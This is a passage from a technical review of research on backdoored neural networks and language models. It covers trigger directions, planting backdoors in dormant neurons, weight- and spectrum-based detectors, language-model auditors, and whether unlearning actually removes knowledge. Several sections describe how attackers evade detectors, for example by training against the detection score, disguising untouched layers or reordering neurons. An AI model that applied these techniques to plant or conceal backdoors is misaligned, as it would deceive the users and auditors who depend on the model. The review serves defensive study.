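*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced this signal through the residual stream. In the middle and late layers, the signal was in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally represents French. Language-identification probes therefore classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal later caused the switch. A defender who looks for the usual representation of a behaviour can miss a trigger for it.

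A subspace at right angles to French may still have high variance, because ordinary text may use it heavily for other purposes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) is evidence against the idea that the backdoor occupies a separate, idle part of the model. In Gaperon models of three sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The trigger then appeared to reuse the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that normally handle the output language. Pruning the least active components would spare these heads, and deleting the heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language.

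In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied similar backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But switching off the ones in the attention and feed-forward layers rarely stopped the model from changing language, and switching them on rarely caused the change. Features in the residual stream had more effect. Removing them could suppress the behaviour, and activating some produced French or German without the trigger. Deleting the components that best reveal a trigger therefore does not always disable the backdoor.

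### Trigger directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer treats small patches of an image as its tokens and adds one extra token, whose final activations decide the class. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a single direction that carries the trigger in such networks. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger and averaged the change it causes in a layer's activations:

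r = (1/n) Σ (a(xᵢ with trigger) − a(xᵢ))

They then tested the direction with three interventions on 33 backdoored networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet:

- Adding r to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's target class. When the researchers changed only the extra token, the figure was 67.6%.
- Subtracting r from the activations of triggered images raised the share that the network classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.
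- Removing the direction from the weights cut average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

The last intervention replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The network can then no longer write along that direction. Attack success fell below 5% for every attack except one, which blended a pattern into CIFAR-100 images.

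Adding the direction to clean images also produced the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than deletion alone that the direction carries the trigger's signal.

The small loss of clean accuracy agrees with the earlier calculation, in which deleting the right direction does little harm to clean accuracy if clean inputs make little use of that direction. This result is about as good as spectral pruning could achieve. But Karayalçin and colleagues used the trigger to find the direction, and they don't present the method as a practical defence. They didn't test whether a defender could have identified the direction by its variance on clean images, or whether a little retraining would restore the backdoor, as it did in the convolutional networks of Min and colleagues.

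The signal from faint distortions of the whole image, such as WaNet's warping, also reached the extra token in earlier layers than the signal from fixed patterns did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the network can recognise a faint distortion in each patch separately, while a fixed pattern looks different from patch to patch.

This difference led the researchers to develop a detector that needs no data. It measures how strongly the early layers' weights align with the final layer's direction for each class, and reports a backdoor if one class stands out. The detector easily found two faint triggers, WaNet and BPP, but was often borderline on a third and failed completely on patch triggers. It takes about a minute per network, but the researchers expect that an attacker who controls the training could evade it fairly easily.

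### A backdoor in fewer than ten dormant neurons

Training produced all the backdoors above, without anyone choosing where in the network they would form. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to the weights can deliberately place a backdoor in dormant neurons. In three released language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, they repurposed fewer than ten such neurons to carry a trigger, with little change in the models' predictions on benign inputs.

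In the smallest model, the planted behaviour appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test contexts and in none of the benign ones. The researchers measured attack rates by checking what the edited models would write next in recorded contexts, and did not let them act freely. The edited 27-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original on a mathematics test and a test of computer tasks, so a buyer who relied on such benchmarks would not have noticed the change.

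This is direct evidence that an attacker can put hidden behaviour in idle parts of a model. The same experiment tested whether a defender could find the edit by examining the weights, without a clean copy of the model for comparison. The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) and 103 clean ones from public sources. The edited checkpoints were all variants of the same three models, while the clean ones included many others.

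#### A detector based on weight norms

In these models, each neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer has three lists of weights, two for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it. The detector computes the length, or norm, of each list for every neuron in the last layer. It then uses two features:

- The sum of the logarithms of the three norms, scored by how unusually high or low it is for that layer.
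- The neuron's rank on each norm separately, with a higher score for ranks near the top or bottom of the layer.

Each checkpoint gets the score of its most extreme neuron. Zeng and colleagues developed these features by studying how language models identified edited checkpoints, and added three more based on how the edit works. They then trained a simple classifier on 151 checkpoints. The table shows the classifier's results on the remaining 66.

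| Features | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two norm features | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Three features from the edit's design | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The norms alone caught most of the edits but raised many false alarms. Norms may help because a repurposed neuron has to stay inactive on ordinary text yet outweigh the rest of the model when the trigger appears, which is hard to achieve with ordinary weights. Li and colleagues used a similar contrast in image networks when they looked for large weights that do little for clean accuracy.

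The test is easier than a real search would be. The researchers split the checkpoints at random, so the classifier was trained and tested on edits of the same three models. Almost every version of those models in the collection was edited, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the models themselves. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits, and they didn't try edits designed to evade the detector.

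The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since 3 false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%.

#### Audits by language models

Zeng and colleagues also asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours, in which the auditor could inspect the checkpoint's weights and run it. The auditor received no reference copy and no hint about the trigger or where an edit might be. It then had to call the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined. The "no decision" column includes the undetermined verdicts and four failed audits.

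| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra never labeled any checkpoint "clean", so it never mislabeled an edited one that way. Its "edited" labels were right 83 times out of 84. Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 96 checkpoints "clean", but it also gave that label to 47 that contained a backdoor. About a third of its "clean" labels were therefore wrong, although that share depends on how many checkpoints in the collection were edited.

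Astra may be better than the feature detector for screening large numbers of models because it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public website contains such an edit. At the measured rates, the feature detector would flag about 106 clean models for every edited one it caught, and Astra would flag about 13. However, Astra would miss more of the edited models, and each of its audits can take hours.

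### The spectrum of a fine-tuning update

Many people download only a LoRA adapter, the small update that turns a known base model into a specialised one. A defender can then analyse the update ΔW without the base model's weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is often a simple link between a trigger and a response, which should concentrate the update in a few directions. They examine the four weight matrices of the attention component in one layer. For each matrix's update, they compute five statistics:

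- the largest singular value σ₁
- the overall size of the update
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy of the singular values' shares
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers separated 50 benign adapters from 50 poisoned ones without error in each of three model families. The two measures of size were the least useful on their own. The other three, which measured how concentrated the update was, separated the groups much better.

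The poisoned adapters had lower entropy than benign ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues found higher entropy in the gradients of poisoned examples. The two findings are compatible because an adapter sums the updates from a whole training run, while each gradient comes from a single example. Together, they mean there is no general rule about what a backdoor's spectrum looks like.

The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The classifier was trained on 100 poisoned adapters with the same two kinds of trigger as the test, and no attacker tried to evade it.

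*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a public collection of backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B. When the detector was trained on one attack and tested on another, its average AUROC was 0.48, where 0.5 is guessing. It did little better when trained and tested on the same attack, scoring between 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks. The collection contains only two of the four attention matrices, which may explain part of the drop.

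Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, computes similar statistics for every attention head in every layer. This keeps local differences that a summary of a whole matrix would average away. Its results depended strongly on how much the test resembled the training:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attacks and adapter types seen in training | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on news classification left out of training (average) | 0.943 |
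| Training on many datasets and adapter types, with the "Alpaca" attack left out | 0.635 |
| Training on other adapter types, tested on AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that spreads its capacity unevenly across the model. The detector scored 0.263 on AdaLoRA adapters, which is worse than guessing, because it usually rated the clean ones as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. It had evidently learned spectral features that depend on how an adapter was trained as well as on whether it contains a backdoor. Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test an attacker who imitates the spectrum of a benign adapter.

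### Reading the trigger from the weights

The detectors above give a verdict but no trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover part of the trigger phrase without ever running the suspect model. The method requires the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each token k in the vocabulary, it computes

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and x(k) is the input that the matrix typically receives when the current token is k. The base model supplies x(k).

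The earlier calculation of the penalty for hiding a change used the same quantity, squared and averaged over clean inputs. Khilar checks one token at a time, so a response that disappears in the average can still stand out. This search is possible because the vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the possible secret directions in the cryptographic example.

The raw scores aren't useful by themselves because they mostly reflect the base model. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tuned versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above that token's average across clean versions, and reports the token with the highest result at any of the early layers scanned.

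For the test, Khilar fine-tuned two small language models to answer questions about capital cities. When a secret phrase was present, the models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the secret phrase.

Attackers could defeat the method in two ways:

- **Keeping the backdoor out of the layers it reads.** When the attacker also disguised those untouched layers, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. One of the two disguises ruined the backdoor itself in four of eight models, but the other had no cost.
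- **Training against the score.** An attacker who knew the formula and penalised a high score during training reduced recovery to 0 of 2. Attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change.

In the second case, the trigger still ranked first in at least one location in every model, but taking the highest score across locations now gave a different token. A better way of combining the scores might recover the trigger, though an attacker could then train against that method as well.

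Khilar also restored all the weights that the method uses to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The trace in those weights was clear enough to identify the trigger, but the backdoor didn't depend on it. A defender who deletes the most suspicious part of a model may therefore remove the evidence of a backdoor without disabling it.

### Weights, activations and outputs compared

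In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared each with the original model by its weights, its activations on ordinary text and its output probabilities. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens. To compare the methods, the researchers checked how high a word that names the planted behaviour appeared in these lists.

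The best method took the singular value decomposition of the weight changes and kept the four largest directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. It then estimated how each direction would affect the model's output. The method's first ten tokens included a word naming the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. The backdoor changes were therefore in the largest directions of the update, even though the backdoored behaviour never appears on ordinary prompts.

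Half of the settings used a backdoored model trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. This training pushed the relevant word far down the lists produced by the activation and output methods, which depend on the backdoor leaving a trace when the model processes ordinary text. It mostly did not affect the best weight method.

Two other evasions defeated the direct subtraction of weights but not the comparisons of activations and outputs. In the first, the attacker reorders the neurons inside a layer, which does not change what the network computes but produces large weight differences everywhere. In the second, the attacker trains only the matrices that read from the residual stream, while the subtraction method examines only the matrices that write to it. No method worked against every evasion.

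Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger in the reading matrices ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The high rank showed that fine-tuning had made the phrase important, which isn't proof of a backdoor. Khilar guarded against a related mistake by adding harmless decoy phrases to the training and counting it as a failure if a decoy was identified as the trigger.

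The scoring also required a word chosen in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to notice that a word like "whale" is strange near the top of a list.

Low activity on clean inputs hides a backdoor only from tests that use clean inputs. A dormant neuron that carries a trigger must still change the output when the trigger appears, so its activation can stand out then, and its weights can stand out even before. Activity-based methods such as fine-pruning use neither sign, and on clean data a neuron repurposed for a backdoor looks much like the harmless dormant neurons in its layer.

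## What dormant neurons and weak directions do in ordinary models

Deleting dormant neurons and weak directions is a safe precaution only if they do nothing useful in an untampered model. Some may do nothing, but others control how confident the model is or keep its attention working, and testing accuracy on clean data can miss some of the damage from deleting them.

### Neurons that never fire

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of text through OPT models and counted the neurons that never fired. The text included Wikipedia, Reddit, code, mathematics problems, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. OPT is a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use the ReLU, so a neuron that isn't firing outputs exactly zero.

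In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, probably because it normalises its activations at a different point in each layer than the other models in the family do.

Deleting a dead neuron changes nothing on those 20 million tokens, but it could change the model's output on other text. Voita and colleagues point out that the neuron may be unable to fire, or may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a neuron fires at random on one token in 10 million. It has about a 14% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million tokens, yet it would fire about 18,000 times in the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data.

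Other neurons in the same layers make such specialists plausible. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". If the model has a neuron just for "weather", it may also have one for a rare surname or a word in a language that the sample barely covers. Other neurons fire only at the first few positions of the input, regardless of the text, so they would look dead in a test that skipped those positions.

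Zeng and colleagues wrote a backdoor into language models using neurons in the last layer, where OPT has no dead neurons. Those neurons were dormant in the broader sense that switching them off barely changed the model's predictions.

### Weak activations in newer models

The same count doesn't work for most newer language models, because their neurons rarely output exactly zero. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, instead measured how many neurons a model needs at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

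The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons.

These figures don't mean that 80% or 90% of a model's neurons are dormant, because the most active neurons change from token to token. A neuron that is dispensable for one token may be essential for the next. A defender who prunes a model has to delete the same neurons for all inputs.

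Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. A model given these descriptions could write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. So even a corpus about 500 times as large as the OPT sample didn't activate the neurons across their full range.

### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons look idle because they write to directions that have little direct effect on the model's output. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix's singular values drop to nearly zero after about the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions have almost no direct effect on the scores.

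*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied a group of last-layer neurons that write almost entirely to these directions. Their weights are unusually large, which suggests the neurons are useful, because weight decay normally shrinks the weights of useless neurons.

The neurons work through a normalisation step just before the unembedding. Leaving out some constants, the scores are

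scores = W(x − m)/s

where x is the residual stream, m is the average of its entries, s is their standard deviation and W is the unembedding matrix. Activity in a direction that W ignores leaves Wx almost unchanged but makes s larger, so all the scores shrink together. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 4, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If s doubles, the difference falls to 2 and the probability to 88%. The first token is still the favourite, but the model is less sure of it.

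To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with s held constant. Holding s constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it, for six of the suspected confidence neurons.

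They also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because it can repeat what it has seen. When they stopped one of the six neurons from rising above its average level in the first half, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally lowers the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters had such neurons, although the effects varied between models.

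A defender who deleted these neurons might not notice the harm. The model's top prediction would rarely change, so its accuracy would stay about the same while its confidence became less reliable. The neurons could also cause false alarms in backdoor searches, because the methods of Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both rely on unusual weight sizes.

### Weak directions and attention sinks

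In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the weakest 5% are 256 of 5,120 directions. Cancedda suspected that the model might use them to carry information over long stretches of text without disturbing its next prediction, but found that their main use was different.

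An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which is called an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward part of one early layer marks the first token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions. The last few layers erase this vector.

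Without this vector, the model stops writing coherent text. When Cancedda removed weak directions just after the vector appears, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears with a string of letters and numbers. It wrote fluently about bears when Cancedda kept the weakest 5% of directions and removed the next-weakest 10%.

Another experiment tested whether disrupting the sink caused the sudden rise in loss. Cancedda swapped the weak components with those at the same position in a different text instead of deleting them. Every text starts with the same special token, so the swap left the sink intact while scrambling the weak components everywhere else. Swapping the weakest 5% did not cause the sudden rise that deleting them had.

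With the sink preserved, Cancedda could remove 25% of the directions after layer 12, and the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda suggests that some layers may have spare capacity. But perplexity rose by about 31%, so the model was making some use of the removed directions. The tests used a small sample of text and covered only LLaMA 2 models before any fine-tuning for chat.

The sink also shows that a single measure of idleness can mislead. Its direction has a small singular value in the unembedding matrix but a very large activation at the first token. That activation is the same in every text, so its variance across first tokens is zero, as with neuron B in the earlier table. A defender who measured variance only at the first token would classify the direction as idle. Fixing the activation there at its average value would do no harm, but setting it to zero would remove the sink.

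### Small singular values after fine-tuning

The weak directions in a model's other weight matrices may become more important during fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time, either before or after fine-tuning the model on the questions.

Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning changed final accuracy by no more than the variation between five training runs, but deleting them afterwards severely reduced it. Deleting the largest tenth left the model close to random guessing in both cases. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values and their axes, and that alignment training might too. If so, a defender who deletes them from a finished chat model could remove some of its safety training.

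The comparison has a weakness, because only a model that loses directions before fine-tuning can learn to work around the loss during fine-tuning. The small singular values might therefore have been just as useful before fine-tuning. The same researchers' Pythia experiment, described earlier, supports this possibility, because the smallest singular values of some matrices mattered there without this kind of fine-tuning.

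*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) seems to contradict their conclusion. Fine-tuning changed singular values by at most 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated among the largest or smallest values. Restoring the original values had a negligible effect on performance. But this experiment left the new axes in place, whereas Staats and colleagues deleted singular values together with their axes. Both results would hold if fine-tuning stores what the model learns by turning the axes.

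There may also be no natural cutoff between strong and weak directions. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, draws on the results of Staats and colleagues to argue that the singular values of these matrices decline gradually. In GPT-2's unembedding matrix, by contrast, they drop sharply to nearly zero.

### When deletion improves the answers

Deleting small singular values can also make a model better. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, call their method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. It takes one weight matrix from a trained model and keeps only its r largest singular values:

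W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is replaced by Wᵣ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding output and input axes. The method requires no new parameters and no further training. Sharma and colleagues found that it often improved performance significantly across several language models and datasets. The gains came mainly from feed-forward matrices in the later layers.

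The full model often gave a generic word as its answer to questions that only the reduced model got right. Sharma and colleagues read this as a conflict within the matrix, in which the strong directions support the right answer and the weak ones add noise that favours common words. In the terms used earlier, the right answer was a latent capability that the weak directions masked rather than contained, and deleting them made it appear in the output.

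*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports results consistent with this and attributes the generic answers to simple word associations in the feed-forward layers. For example, some words often follow "in" regardless of the rest of the passage. Truncating a feed-forward matrix weakens these associations, so the model relies more on the context.

The improvement depends on choosing the right matrix and r. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model and dataset, so their results don't show that deleting weak directions generally helps. Staats and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with their own work to timing, because they find that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. The choice of test may also matter. A preference for common words hurts on questions with a specific answer but helps predict ordinary text, where the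 common word is often correct. The same deletion could therefore raise accuracy on such questions and worsen perplexity.

For a defender, LASER is a warning that spectral pruning could bring out a suppressed ability as well as remove one.

### One main job per neuron

Researchers have long suspected that neural networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts, an idea known as superposition. If so, a hidden behaviour could be spread over many neurons and be undetectable from any one of them.

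*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that this mixing is much rarer than researchers thought. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

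Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with one function and expanded into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example from an early image network, in which a car detector passed its signal to neurons for dogs. Cammarata and a colleague had thought the network was storing the car in a hidden combination of neurons for later layers to read, but the essay reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

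The 90% figure is a rough estimate. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of leading models.

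Other measurements support part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

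One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when naming the author of the fourth Gospel and when naming a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention that word. An auditor searching dormant neurons can't rely on such descriptions, because a neuron that never fires on the available text has no activations to describe. But the weights fix what the neuron would add to the residual stream, so the auditor can examine that without knowing the trigger.

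*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a second study by the same researchers, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors. The researchers also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which is evidence against the idea that behaviour learned in fine-tuning is stored by default in previously unused neurons.

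Ordinary knowledge is harder to remove neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Deleting a few dormant neurons is therefore unlikely to erase a fact the model learned in the usual way.

A deliberately planted backdoor can be much smaller, which makes it harder to find. Zeng and colleagues needed fewer than ten neurons for theirs. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million feed-forward neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, an auditor still has roughly 65,000 to 130,000 to check.

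## What relearning recovers after unlearning or suppression

An auditor can also look for hidden knowledge without inspecting neurons, by training the model briefly and seeing what comes back. When the model has been through unlearning, this is called a relearning attack. If the knowledge returns after a few training steps, the model probably never lost it. But the training may have taught the model the answers, so a good test has to rule that out.

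### What a model without the knowledge would do

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that relearning speed is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the knowledge returns after 200 steps, that could be fast or slow. The right baseline is a model that never had the knowledge and gets the same training, which is the control Min and colleagues used for image backdoors. If only the unlearned model recovers the knowledge, its weights must have kept some information about it.

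For language models the control is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch on data that leaves the subject out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of its filters dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents without visibly harming other abilities.

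The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed from their training data. Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. So a model that really lacks this knowledge acquires it slowly, even from text about the subject.

In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia. They did the same with an unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous text. The circuit-broken model soon answered the dangerous questions again. The filtered models' scores didn't change, so the articles evidently didn't teach the subject, and the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge all along.

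Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. On its biology questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Scores still often rose when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and they suspect that the models had become better at exploiting hints in the questions. A small gain after relearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has returned.

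### Facts that nobody can guess from one another

Deeb and Roger found a way to test for retained knowledge without training a new model from scratch. They start from a definition. An unlearning procedure U has fully removed the answer Y to a question if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights before unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity gives any information about the other. For example, if the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had truly forgotten the year should look no different.

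Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them into two groups, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune it on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so step 3 can't teach the model the facts in V, though it can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. If the model then answers questions about V much better than chance, it must have kept those facts in its weights.

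The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from different subject areas, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. T had 628 facts and V had 157. Unlearning used the facts written as plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when the input concerns the forbidden subject, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

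Their measure of success is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

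The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. Guessing alone still produces a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that only guesses scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 62%, four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score. Most of the knowledge is still there, but somewhat less than 88% of it.

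The birthdays gave different results. Because they were invented, the model had to learn them by fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger could run the ideal control on a model that had never seen them. After training on T, that model scored at most 31.2% on V, where guessing would give 25%. Since this was its best result, part of the small excess may be luck. The facts in T therefore seem to provide almost no information about those in V.

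The recovery rate on the birthdays was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. In a related experiment, the model learned 98% of the birthdays. If it did equally well here, a model that never saw them would have a recovery rate of about 32%, so these two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Benchmarks that teach facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

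Only the birthdays had this control. For the other sets, the independence of the facts is an assumption. It is safest for the years and less safe for exam subjects, where a skill learned in one might help in another. The test is also less informative when it fails than when it succeeds, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and training on T might then not recover V even though the weights still contained it.

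### Relearning from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, recovered unlearned answers by fine-tuning models on text that didn't contain them. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on material from and about the Harry Potter novels, made it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on passages from which they had removed every sentence with the word "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. The fine-tuning recovered the name more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

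They also tested hazardous knowledge from WMDP. They retrained on general background from public articles, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. For one model, gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set) cut the average grade to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2, close to the original level. Some of this gain may be restored fluency, because the grades measured relevance and the unlearned model had been writing broken text, which training on any well-formed paragraphs might repair.

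A toy experiment shows how a forgotten word can return without appearing in the retraining text. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the lists, cut off right after "Anthony". The table shows how often it then wrote the pair.

| Length of the retraining | Pair occurred once in the original lists | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
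|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning made both names less likely but left the link between them intact. Once "Anthony" became likely again, so did "Mark", if the original link was strong.

#### Topic or sentence structure

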